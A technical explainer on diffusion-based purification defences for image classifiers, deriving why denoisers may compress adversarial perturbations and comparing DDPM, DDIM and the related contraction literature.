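# Input-space compression by diffusion denoisers as an explanation of adversarial robustness

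## How diffusion models are used to clean images, and the compression hypothesis

Diffusion-based purification defends image classifiers against deliberate tampering. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by altering the photograph too slightly for a person to notice. To counter this, the defender adds noise to every incoming image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, which is a neural network trained for that task, and passes the result to the classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard version of this procedure, called DiffPure.

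The defence works to a degree, but researchers disagree about why. In *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, Liu and Wei (2025) attribute part of the protection to compression. They argue that the diffusion model maps a neighbourhood of similar images to a much smaller neighbourhood, which shrinks the attacker's change before it reaches the classifier.

### Attacks and how to score them

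An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a classifier will err. A budget limits the size of the change. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and ships. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all, and each value is one of 256 levels. The usual budget on this dataset is 8/255, which means the attacker may change every value, but none by more than 8 levels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest such change has a Euclidean length of $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1.74.

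Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the system labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under attack, and it depends as much on the attack as on the defence. A weak attack leaves many images correctly labelled, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the defence's accuracy against a better attack. Good attacks on purification also take a lot of computation, which is why Nie and colleagues mostly computed robust accuracy on a random subset of 512 test images.

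The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). Write $f$ for the purifier, $g$ for the classifier behind it, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the classifier's loss, which is large when the label comes out wrong. The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any value that has left the budget, and repeats:

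$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + a \cdot \mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(g(f(x^{(k)})),\, y\big)\right)$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the attacked image after $k$ rounds, $a$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the operation that pulls the image back inside the budget.

Purification complicates this procedure in two ways. First, the purifier uses random noise, so the gradient for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. Attackers usually handle this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws before each step (Nie and colleagues used 20). Second, an exact gradient takes a lot of computation because it has to run backwards through every denoising step. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids this by running the real purifier forwards but replacing it with a simpler function, often one that returns its input unchanged, when computing the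 gradient. The attack is weaker if this function approximates the purifier poorly.

### Adding noise and taking it out

A diffusion model learns from images that its trainers have spoiled with known amounts of Gaussian noise. The spoiling has a fixed number of steps, typically 1,000, and step $t$ has a noise level $\beta_t$, a small positive number that the designers set in advance. With $\alpha_t = 1 - \beta_t$, one step of the forward process is

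$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The image $x_{t-1}$ fades a little, and a little noise comes in. The symbol $\epsilon$ stands for an array of independent standard normal numbers, one for every pixel value. Because sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, $t$ such steps collapse into one:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

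where $x_0$ is the original image and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product $\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$, which falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows.

On the common linear schedule, $\beta_t$ rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the thousandth. By step 100, $\bar\alpha_t$ has fallen to about 0.90, so the image is multiplied by about 0.95 and carries noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models usually take pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, where the attacker's limit of 8 levels equals 0.063. The typical noise on a pixel is therefore about five times the largest change the attacker may make, but the picture is still recognisable.

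The network, which the literature writes as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, takes the noisy image and the step number and returns a guess at $\epsilon$. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to make the squared error of that guess small. The guess at the noise is also, after rearranging the equation above, a guess at the clean image:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

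$\epsilon_\theta$ also estimates the score, up to a negative factor. The score is the gradient of the log density of the noised data, and it points in the direction in which images become more probable.

One could stop at $\hat x_0$, but many different clean images might lie behind the same noisy one, and a single guess tends to blur them together. Samplers therefore go back gradually. The denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM) uses the step

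$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - \gamma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad \gamma_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

The numerator subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, and dividing by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ undoes the fading of that step. The last term then adds fresh noise $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, another quantity that the schedule fixes. The denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM) leaves out the fresh noise:

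$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

DDIM estimates the clean image, then adds noise to reach the level of step $t-1$. It reuses the predicted noise instead of drawing new noise, so $x_t$ fully determines the result.

### The DiffPure procedure

The defender starts with a CIFAR-10 image $x$, without knowing whether it has been perturbed, and applies these parts as follows.

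1. Choose a purification depth, here $t = 100$ of 1,000. Draw $\epsilon$ and compute the noised image $x_{100}$ from $x$ with the one-line formula.
2. Apply the denoising step at $t = 100$, then at 99, and so on down to 1, drawing fresh noise $z$ along the way. The outcome is the purified image $f(x)$.
3. Give $f(x)$ to an ordinary classifier $g$ and report its label.

Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model, which learned to denoise without seeing any attacks, has to be retrained. Nie and colleagues describe the procedure in continuous time, with a depth of $t^* = 0.1$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and solve a stochastic differential equation in place of the discrete steps listed above. They reported a robust accuracy of about 70% at a budget of 8/255, but later evaluations found much lower accuracy.

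Depth is the setting that matters most. Adding more noise masks more of the perturbation, but it also masks more of the image's content, and past some point the model generates a plausible picture of something else. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues got a clean accuracy of 91.0% at $t^* = 0.075$ and 89.0% at $t^* = 0.1$. As the depth grew, clean accuracy kept falling, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. They also proved a bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound is the full length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with depth, so it supports keeping the depth small but doesn't show that purification shrinks perturbations.

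Later researchers vary the sampler as well as the depth. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the procedure with DDPM, which draws random noise during both noising and denoising, and with DDIM, which draws it only during noising. Liu and Wei, a separate team, add reverse-only sampling, which skips step 1 and denoises the input directly, as though it were already a noisy image. All of these purifiers can share the same trained network, so differences between them come from how one runs it.

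### Three other explanations

Nie and colleagues gave two explanations for why this should help. The first is that purification removes the perturbation and recovers the image the attacker started from, so that the outputs "match the clean images". The second is that adding more noise makes the distributions of attacked and clean images statistically harder to tell apart, which they proved for the forward process. Evidence for the second explanation is not necessarily evidence for the first, because the distributions can move closer together while hardly any individual image returns to its original.

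Liu and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that the randomness of the procedure misleads the attacker. The attacker cannot know which noise the defender will draw, and so pushes the image in a direction that works poorly for that draw. If this fully explained the robustness, an attacker who knew the noise in advance would meet almost no resistance.

### The compression hypothesis

The compression hypothesis concerns how the purifier behaves once the noise is fixed. A noise realisation, written $\xi$, is the complete set of random draws in one run. For DDPM at depth 100, it contains the array $\epsilon$ from the noising and the arrays $z$ from the denoising steps, around a hundred arrays of 3,072 numbers each. For DDIM, it is the single array $\epsilon$. Experimenters fix $\xi$ by fixing the seeds of the random number generator. The purifier $f_\xi$ is then a deterministic function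 from images to images, so one can compare its outputs for two nearby inputs.

Let $x_0$ be a clean image and $\delta$ a small perturbation. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f_\xi(x_0 + \delta) = f_\xi(x_0) + J_\xi(x_0)\,\delta + o(\|\delta\|).$$

The term $f_\xi(x_0)$ is the purified version of the clean image, which Liu and Wei call the anchor point. The Jacobian $J_\xi(x_0)$ is a table of 3,072 × 3,072 numbers, each of which is the rate at which one output value changes with one input value. The last term is an error that becomes negligible relative to $\delta$ as $\delta$ shrinks.

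Everything so far is calculus and holds for any smooth purifier. The Jacobian stretches or shrinks a perturbation by a factor, called the gain, that depends on the perturbation's direction. There are always 3,072 mutually perpendicular input directions that the Jacobian maps to perpendicular output directions, and the gains along them are its singular values. According to the compression hypothesis, most of these gains are well below 1 for typical images and noise realisations.

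A purifier can shrink most perturbations and still leave some attacks intact. Consider an image with only two pixel values, and suppose the purifier has a gain of 0.1 on the first and 1 on the second. It would reduce a perturbation of (0.03, 0.03) to (0.003, 0.03), and an attacker who changed only the second value would lose none of the perturbation. An image with 3,072 values may have thousands of directions that the purifier shrinks and a few dozen that it doesn't. A random perturbation would then shrink a great deal, but one aimed along those few dozen directions need not.

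The equation does not require the anchor point to equal $x_0$. The purified clean image may lie some distance from the original, and its position varies with the noise realisation. Compression differs from a return to the clean image because the whole neighbourhood can move away from the original and still shrink around its new centre. The classifier receives the anchor point plus a shrunken perturbation, so the defence holds for a given image when the classifier labels the anchor correctly and no shrunken perturbation can change that label. If every direction had a gain of 0.25, a perturbation of length 1 would reach the classifier with length 0.25.

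The formula requires both images to pass through the purifier under the same $\xi$. Otherwise, the difference between the outputs includes the difference between two anchor points. The linear term is also only an approximation, since a budget of 8/255 is small but not infinitesimal, and its accuracy needs to be checked. Liu and Wei avoid part of this difficulty by using a compression rate, the ratio of output distance to input distance for an actual pair of images.

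### Where the idea came from

The thought that a good image model should contract its surroundings is older than diffusion models. It goes back to work on autoencoders, networks that turn an input into an internal code (with an encoder) and then rebuild the input from the code (with a decoder). Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), in *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, trained one with a penalty on the squared entries of the encoder's Jacobian:

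$$\sum_x \Big( \text{reconstruction error}(x) + \lambda\,\|J(x)\|_F^2 \Big)$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. On its own the penalty would favour an encoder that gives every image the same code. The reconstruction error prevents this, since the decoder must be able to tell training images apart. The encoder ends up contracting strongly in directions in which real images hardly vary and weakly in directions in which they do. In the language of that literature, real images lie near a low-dimensional data manifold, and the strong contraction is off the manifold.

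Rifai and colleagues also measured the effect at finite distances, using what they called a contraction ratio. They took a validation image and a random point at a set distance from it, and compared how far apart the two were before and after encoding. The compression rate is closely related to this ratio. They also reported a link between contraction and performance. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the contractive autoencoder had the smallest average Jacobian norm and, after further training as a classifier, the lowest test error, 1.14%. A plain autoencoder had an error of 1.78% and a norm more than twenty times larger. Among the models in between, a smaller norm did not always come with a lower error, and all the errors were measured on ordinary images, not adversarial ones.

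The penalty was explicit there, whereas a diffusion model has no such term in its training. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, supplied the missing connection. Take an autoencoder that learns to rebuild clean inputs from copies with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let $r(x)$ be its output. They showed that for small $\sigma$, if $r(x)$ approaches $x$ as the noise vanishes, the training loss equals

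$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|r(x)-x\|^2 + \sigma^2\left\|\frac{\partial r(x)}{\partial x}\right\|_F^2\right] + o(\sigma^2).$$

The second term is a contraction penalty with strength $\sigma^2$ on the complete map from image to image, so training a network to denoise also trains it to contract. Alain and Bengio also showed that $(r(x)-x)/\sigma^2$ approaches the score, which is the quantity a diffusion model estimates. However, their results are for vanishing noise, and the noise at depth 100 is not small, so they make compression in a diffusion purifier likely but don't establish how much to expect.

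Gu and Rigazio (2014) made the first attempt to turn this into a defence in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They put a denoising autoencoder in front of a classifier and found that it removed a substantial part of the adversarial noise. But when they attacked the autoencoder and classifier together as one network, they found new adversarial examples with even smaller distortions than before. They then proposed training the whole network with a contraction-style penalty.

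The work on diffusion models that led to the compression hypothesis began with a 2023 manuscript by Liu and Wei, *Dissecting gradient masking and denoising in diffusion models for adversarial purification*. A defence masks gradients when it spoils the attacker's gradients without removing the underlying weakness. Liu and Wei credit that manuscript with the technique of fixing the random seeds during both attack and test, which Liu and colleagues arrived at independently. The 2025 paper focused on compression, and a revised version is titled *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*.

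### Three claims to keep apart

"Compression explains robustness" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The weakest claim is that compression occurs. It concerns only the purifier, so one can test it without a classifier or an attack, by passing pairs of nearby images through $f_\xi$ and comparing the distances between them before and after. Because the claim is about the whole process, it can be true even if some stages push images apart. In *When Does Diffusion Purification Amplify Perturbations?* (2026), clean and attacked images that shared the same noise diverged during the early denoising steps and moved partly back together near the end.

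A stronger claim is that compression predicts robustness, meaning that purifiers that compress more also have higher robust accuracy when the attacker knows the noise realisation. This prediction can fail because robust accuracy also depends on the classifier and the attack. The compression rate is an average over random perturbations, while an attacker searches for directions in which the purifier shrinks little and the classifier is sensitive. Gu and Rigazio's result is one example. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) provide another in *DiffBreak*, where they prove that gradient-based attacks on the combined system effectively target the diffusion model rather than the classifier, and conclude that purified outputs need not be natural images. The prediction holds only if purifiers with higher average compression also shrink adversarial perturbations more.

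Liu and Wei make the strongest claim, a causal one, when they write that compression "underlies" the improvement in robustness. Their main evidence is a regular relation between compression rate and robust accuracy across samplers and depths. But purifying at depth 150 instead of 50 also moves the anchor point, erases more detail, and brings the noised populations closer together, and any of these changes might explain some of the improvement.

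A purifier can also compress images without protecting the classifier. If it returned the same grey square for every input, its gain would be zero in all directions, but the classifier could only guess. Dimming every image to a tenth of its brightness would shrink each perturbation tenfold, but it would shrink the differences between cats and ships just as much, and a classifier adapted to dim images would be no safer than before. Rifai and colleagues made the same point about their encoder, noting that contraction that is equal at all distances is only rescaling. A test of the causal claim therefore has to change the gains around an anchor point without changing the anchor or the classifier's margin for error there.

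## Why denoising should shrink differences between nearby inputs

Alain and Bengio linked denoising to contraction in the limit of vanishing noise, but purifiers use far more noise than that. Another result, which holds at any noise level, gives an ideal denoiser's gains exactly in terms of how uncertain the clean image remains given the noisy one. With a little algebra, one can then derive what a complete purifier should do to a perturbation.

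### The gains of an ideal denoiser

To undo the fading of the forward process, divide the noised image $x_t$ by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$:

$$y = x_0 + \sqrt{v}\;\epsilon, \qquad v = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}$$

Now $y$ is the clean image plus Gaussian noise of variance $v$. At depth 100, $v$ is about 0.115.

The guess with the smallest expected squared error is $D(y)$, the average of all the clean images that could have produced $y$, weighted by their posterior probability given $y$. A diffusion network is trained on squared error, so with perfect training its guess $\hat x_0$ would equal $D(y)$.

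Tweedie's formula connects this average to the score. The density of noisy images is the density of clean images smeared out by the noise:

$$p(y) = \int p(x_0)\,\mathcal{N}(y;\,x_0,\,vI)\,dx_0$$

Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to $y$ brings down a factor $(x_0-y)/v$. If one then divides by $p(y)$, the integral becomes a posterior average, and the result is

$$\nabla \log p(y) = \frac{D(y)-y}{v}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad D(y) = y + v\,\nabla\log p(y).$$

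So the best guess at the clean image is the noisy image plus a step along the score, scaled by the noise variance. The formula is much older than diffusion models. According to *Physics Matters in PnP* (2026), the statistician Robbins derived a scalar version and credited Tweedie, and Miyasawa found it independently. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook, gives a version that includes the fading factor.

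For contraction one needs the derivative of $D$, which says how much the guess moves when the noisy image moves. By Bayes' rule, the log posterior is $\log p(y\mid x_0) + \log p(x_0) - \log p(y)$. Its gradient with respect to $y$ is $(x_0-y)/v$ minus the score, and Tweedie's formula turns that into $(x_0 - D(y))/v$. Differentiating the average therefore gives

$$J_D(y) = \frac{1}{v}\int x_0\,\big(x_0-D(y)\big)^{\!\top} p(x_0\mid y)\,dx_0 = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid y)}{v}.$$

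*On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) gives the same derivation with a different noise schedule, which changes only the scaling factor in front.

The gain in any principal direction is the clean image's remaining variance given $y$, divided by the variance of the noise. For example, if the clean image has a standard deviation of 0.1 in some direction given $y$, the gain there is 0.01/0.115, or about 0.09. If the remaining variance is larger than the noise variance, the gain is above 1 and the denoiser expands differences.

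On average, the ideal denoiser can't amplify small differences between inputs. The posterior variances, summed over all directions, equal its expected squared error. Averaged over directions and noisy images, the gain is therefore the share of the squared noise that remains after denoising. Returning $y$ unchanged would leave a share of 1, and the ideal denoiser by definition does at least as well. If it removes nine tenths of the squared noise, its average gain is 0.1. This is the basic reason to expect compression from a good denoiser, and it requires no assumption about what images look like. However, the argument applies only to the ideal denoiser $D$, because a network can come close to $D$ in its outputs and still have a rather different Jacobian.

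The Jacobian has another form, which is handy for seeing where contraction will fail. A theorem in *Score-Based Turbo Message Passing for Plug-and-Play Compressive Image Recovery* (2025) gives the posterior covariance as $vI + v^2\,\nabla^2\log p(y)$, so that

$$J_D(y) = I + v\,\nabla^2\log p(y).$$

The gain is below 1 in directions where the log density of noisy images curves downwards, as it does around a peak or across a ridge. It is above 1 where the log density curves upwards, as in the dip between two peaks.

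### Gaussian data

Suppose that clean images vary along some direction with a Gaussian distribution of variance $s$, independently of all other directions. The posterior variance is then $sv/(s+v)$, and the gain of the ideal denoiser is

$$\frac{s}{s+v}.$$

This is the fraction of the variance in $y$ that comes from images rather than noise. In directions where images vary a lot, a difference between two inputs probably reflects a difference between images, so the denoiser keeps most of it. In directions where images hardly vary, a difference of the same size is probably noise, so the denoiser removes most of it.

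A purifier takes a hundred small steps instead of a single jump, but with Gaussian data the DDPM sampler ends up in the same place. Write $v_t$ for the noise variance at step $t$. Now take two runs that start a little apart and use the same noise realisation. At every step both runs add the same random array $\sigma_t z$, so it drops out when one subtracts one run from the other. What remains is the deterministic part of the step, which multiplies the difference by

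$$\frac{s+v_{t-1}}{s+v_t}.$$

In the product over all steps, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving $s/(s+v)$.

DDIM contracts less. It adds no fresh noise, so it has less noise to remove in each step, and in the limit of small steps it moves the image only half as far along the score. Halving the movement takes the square root of the factor above, and the complete run has a gain of

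$$\sqrt{\frac{s}{s+v}}.$$

The randomness in DDPM pushes the outputs of two runs apart when the runs use different noise. When they share noise, the outputs end up closer together than under DDIM, because the randomness comes with a stronger pull along the score. At depth 100 on CIFAR-10, where $v$ is about 0.115, the gains are as follows.

| Standard deviation of the data in the direction | Gain with DDPM, shared noise | Gain with DDIM |
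|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

With the same trained network, the perturbation that reaches the classifier along a direction of standard deviation 0.1 is 3.5 times as large after DDIM as after DDPM. Along a direction of standard deviation 1, neither sampler changes the perturbation much.

These gains also determine how much a random perturbation spread evenly over all directions shrinks. Its squared compression rate is the average of $g^2$ for DDPM and the average of $g$ for DDIM, where $g$ is the DDPM gain in each direction. The two samplers' rates should be far apart if most gains are small or moderate, and close together if gains are near 0 or 1. Liu and Wei measured rates of 0.23 for DDPM and 0.28 for DDIM at depth 100. The Gaussian model can reproduce both rates if DDPM keeps two thirds of a difference in about 12%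 of directions and almost nothing in the rest.

Even when two DDPM runs start from the same $y$, the difference between their outputs has variance $2sv/(s+v)$ if their noise is independent. For a direction of standard deviation 1, the typical gap is 0.45, while the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 0.063.

### One step at a time

Liu and Wei work out the contraction of a single denoising step without assuming Gaussian data. With the noise fixed, one DDPM step has the Jacobian

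$$\kappa_t\,(I - \gamma_t J_\epsilon), \qquad \kappa_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad \gamma_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}},$$

where $J_\epsilon$ is the Jacobian of the noise predictor $\epsilon_\theta$. Apply this to a random perturbation that has the same expected size in all $d$ directions. Its squared length changes on average by the factor

$$\kappa_t^2\left(1 - \frac{2\gamma_t}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\,J_\epsilon + \frac{\gamma_t^2}{d}\,\|J_\epsilon\|_F^2\right).$$

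They drop the last term, because $\gamma_t$ is small, and take the square root:

$$\overline{\mathrm{CR}}_t \approx \kappa_t\left(1-\frac{\gamma_t}{d}\,\nabla\cdot\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)$$

The divergence $\nabla\cdot\epsilon_\theta$ is the trace of $J_\epsilon$, the sum over pixel values of the rate at which the noise predicted for each one rises with that value. If it is positive, raising a pixel value usually raises the noise predicted there, so the sampler subtracts more and the difference between the two inputs shrinks. The noise predictor is a negative multiple of the score, so the score's divergence is then negative. Liu and Wei therefore attribute the compression to a convergent score field, in which the vectors pointing towards more probable images come together.

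This agrees with the posterior covariance. For an ideal network, the divergence works out as

$$\nabla\cdot\epsilon_\theta = \frac{d - \mathrm{tr}\,J_D}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}},$$

which is positive exactly when the average gain of the denoiser is below 1. Averaged over noisy images, it is, for the reason given earlier. What the per-step formula adds is a quantity that one can estimate on a trained network at a particular image.

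The approximation is accurate only when $\gamma_t$ times the eigenvalues of $J_\epsilon$ is small. In a direction with no data variance, that product is $(1-\alpha_t)/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$, which on the linear schedule is 0.02 at step 100, 0.15 at step 10 and over 0.5 at step 2. The formula is therefore much more accurate at the start of denoising than in the last few steps.

The other limit is that the formula describes a fresh random perturbation, and after a few steps the perturbation isn't random any more. The sampler has removed the components that are easy to remove, so the survivors lie mostly in directions with gains near 1. Liu and Wei simulate this for Gaussian data with 3,072 dimensions. In 40 of them, which play the part of the data manifold, the standard deviation is 1, and in the others the data hardly vary. They let a perturbation follow the score for 100 steps of size 0.001. (Their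 list of settings gives 0.01 as the off-manifold standard deviation, but then each step would multiply an off-manifold difference by −9. If 0.01 is the variance, the factor is 0.9, which fits the contraction they describe.)

With these settings, a random perturbation shrinks to 0.90 of its length in the first step and finishes at about 10% of its original length. If the first step's rate had continued, it would have finished at about 0.003%. The off-manifold part almost vanishes, but the part in the 40 manifold directions, initially about 11% of the length, loses only a thousandth of its length per step. Multiplying average per-step rates would therefore overstate the compression about three-thousandfold. Liu and Wei saw the same kind of change when they tracked a random perturbation through a real diffusion purifier. The per-step rate started near the off-manifold value and drifted towards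 the on-manifold one.

They also compare the noising and denoising halves of the purifier, and find that denoising does almost all of the compressing. Noising only scales the image down, by the same factor in every direction. They put the total factor at about 0.90, which looks like a mistake. Each noising step multiplies a difference between inputs by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$, so 100 steps multiply it by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, or 0.95. The figure of 0.90 is $\bar\alpha_t$, the product without the square roots, and the derivation in their appendix has $\alpha_t$ where the main text has $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. The correction slightly strengthens their argument, because noising then accounts for even less of the compression. The denoising steps also cancel this 5% reduction, because their factors $\kappa_t$ multiply to 1/0.95.

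### Where contraction fails

A Gaussian has one peak, and its log density curves downwards everywhere. Data with two peaks behave differently. Let the clean "image" be a single number that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that $v = 0.25$. Given $y$, the odds of +1 against −1 are $e^{2y/v}$, and the posterior average is

$$D(y) = \tanh(y/v) = \tanh(4y).$$

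The gain is the slope of this curve, $4\,(1-\tanh^2 4y)$. It is about 0.005 at the data point $y = 1$ and 4 at $y = 0$, halfway between the two data points. Two inputs 0.01 apart therefore come out about 0.00005 apart near the data point and 0.04 apart near the midpoint. The covariance formula also gives a gain of 4 at the midpoint, because both data values are equally likely there, so the remaining variance is 1, four times the noise variance.

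The gain is above 1 wherever $y$ is within about 0.33 of zero, which is the case for roughly 9% of noisy observations. The average gain over all noisy observations is only about 0.27. So this denoiser shrinks differences on average, and very strongly at typical points, but enlarges them near zero.

The contrast is sharper for a complete run of the sampler, which ends at +1 or −1. With the noise fixed, the purifier is therefore a step function with a single jump. Its gain is zero on either side of the jump, but two inputs on opposite sides end up 2 apart, however close together they started.

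How far this carries over to images depends on the distance between the alternatives. For two isolated clean images a distance $2a$ apart, the gain at the midpoint, along the line between them, is $a^2/v$. This can be very large, but it only matters if the noised image gets near the midpoint. Two photographs that differ by 0.5 in every pixel value are about 28 apart, so the midpoint is 14 away from either one. The noise at depth 100 has a standard deviation of only 0.34 along that line, so it will never move the image that far. Large gains are a risk between clean images that are close enough for noise to make them hard to tell apart, such as two versions of the same picture with different fur or a different eye.

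*When Does Diffusion Purification Amplify Perturbations?* found that early denoising steps push clean and attacked images apart, which is hard to reconcile with the Gaussian model. In that model, no step can increase a difference after correcting for the fading, and the correction itself accounts for only about 5% over the whole run. Sustained growth requires either upward curvature in the log density or a network that differs appreciably from the ideal denoiser.

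### What the contraction theorems guarantee

Several groups have proved contraction results for diffusion samplers, mostly for purposes other than defence. Chung, Sim and Ye (2021), in *Come-Closer-Diffuse-Faster*, wanted to speed up image reconstruction. Instead of starting from pure noise, they take a rough reconstruction, add a moderate amount of noise and denoise from there, which is nearly the DiffPure procedure with an extra step that enforces agreement with the measurements. They prove that the squared error $\bar\varepsilon$ obeys

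$$\bar\varepsilon_{\text{final}} \;\le\; \frac{2C\tau}{1-\lambda^2} + \lambda^{2N'}\,\bar\varepsilon_{\text{noised}},$$

where $N'$ is the number of denoising steps, $\lambda < 1$ bounds the contraction of a step, $C$ measures the fresh noise, and $\tau$ depends on the measurement step. The error from the rough start dies away exponentially. The term with $C$ is there because the two runs in the theorem use independent noise, and for DDIM it is zero.

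The contraction rates in *Come Closer Diffuse Faster* match the Gaussian calculation in the special case of zero data variance, $s = 0$. On a schedule without fading, a stochastic step then contracts differences by the ratio of successive noise variances, which is the factor $(s+v_{t-1})/(s+v_t)$ with $s = 0$, and a DDIM step contracts them by the square root of that ratio. The data variance is zero in every direction because the proof, in the paper's 2022 supplement, replaces the learned score with the score given one particular clean image, so every input flows to that image. This simplification may be acceptable for a knee scan with plenty of measurements, and Chung and colleagues did get good MRI reconstructions from only a fiftieth of the usual steps. A purifier has no measurements to narrow down the possible clean images, so we can infer little from the theorem about how much it contracts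 along directions in which natural images differ.

Tang and Zhao (2024), in *Contractive Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, make no such substitution and reach a much less comfortable conclusion. They study how errors in the learned score grow during sampling. In continuous time the forward process has a drift $b$, which fades the image in the usual models, and a noise strength $\sigma(t)$. Let $r_b(t)$ be a lower bound on how fast the drift pushes two points apart, and let $L$ be a bound on how fast the score can change between nearby points. Their condition for contractive sampling is that

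$$r_b(t) - (L+h)\,\sigma^2(t)$$

stays above some positive constant, with $h$ a small margin for errors in the score. The usual models have $r_b \le 0$, so they fail the test. As Tang and Zhao put it, existing models often contract in the forward direction, while theirs are designed to contract backwards.

This doesn't contradict Liu and Wei. The constant $L$ covers the worst case, in which the score pushes points apart at its maximum rate of change everywhere and in every direction. Tang and Zhao note that if the data are strongly log-concave, meaning that the log density curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, the term with $L$ changes sign and the score helps contraction. Gaussian data meet that requirement, but the two-point data don't, and neither would any collection of images that falls into separate clusters. So there is no general guarantee that a purifier contracts,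 though it may still do so at almost every point it actually reaches.

The advantage of stochastic samplers has a counterpart in discrete diffusion, where the data are symbols and the forward process masks them or replaces them at random. *On the Error-Correcting Effects of Stochasticity in Discrete Diffusion* (Yuan, Jeong and Aghazadeh, 2026) uses a contraction coefficient, the largest fraction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions that can remain after a step. If a forward step preserves 90% of the remaining signal, the coefficient under masking is exactly 0.9. Under random replacement, the paper's bound is 0.81 with two symbols but 0.899 with 256, so the advantage over masking nearly disappears for a large alphabet.

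In the reverse direction, a nearly deterministic sampler for masked data has a worst-case coefficient of 1, so contraction is not guaranteed. Extra randomness can lower the coefficient, but it also amplifies later network errors. Yuan and colleagues tested this trade-off on a toy problem with 15 states. The nearly deterministic sampler reached a low error sooner with exact scores, but the stochastic sampler finished with the lower error when they corrupted the scores. They also found that contraction weakens close to the data, where the current state nearly determines the clean one. The Gaussian factor is likewise almost 1 once $v_t$ is far below $s$.

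These results concern whole distributions, though, so they don't imply that a purifier compresses individual images under shared noise.

### How real networks depart from the Gaussian picture

A real diffusion model can't simply be treated as an ideal denoiser, because a denoiser is ideal only for a particular distribution and the model is trained on a finite set. The ideal denoiser for a finite set is a many-point version of the $\tanh$ example. At low noise, as *Physics Matters in PnP* notes, it approximates a rule that returns the nearest stored example. On CIFAR-10, at depth 100, it would return a training photograph for nearly every test photograph. Its gains would be close to zero, but it would be useless as a purifier because the classifier would no longer receive the user's picture.

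*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models and its Applications* (Wang and Vastola, 2024) found that the scores trained networks learn are closer to those of a mixture of low-rank Gaussians than to the exact score of the training set. A low-rank Gaussian is spread out in a few directions and thin in all the others, like a sheet. A denoiser for such a mixture would shrink differences strongly across each sheet and weakly along it, and would expand them in regions where nearby inputs are pulled toward different sheets. A related paper, *The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application* (2023), solves the deterministic sampler for Gaussian data in closed form and likewise concludes that perturbations on the manifold affect the final image more than perturbations off it.

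Wang and Vastola also show, in theory and on trained models, that a single Gaussian describes the score well when the noise is high. The noise in purification at depth 100 isn't that high, with a standard deviation of about a third of the distance from mid-grey to white. The gains in the table above are therefore a guide to the pattern, but are unlikely to be accurate to two decimals.

Liu and Wei's measurements also depart from the Gaussian model. They report systematic deviations in how the compression rate changes during denoising, and suggest that the distribution of images close to the manifold isn't locally Gaussian. The ranking of their samplers also conflicts with the model. A Gaussian model has the same Jacobian at every input, so omitting the noising stage should only remove the fading and make the overall gain about 6% larger. Instead, reverse-only sampling had a lower compression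 rate than DDPM, 0.20 against 0.23. The gain evidently depends on where the input lies, and reverse-only sampling starts from an unusual input, a clean-looking image that the network processes as if it were noisy.

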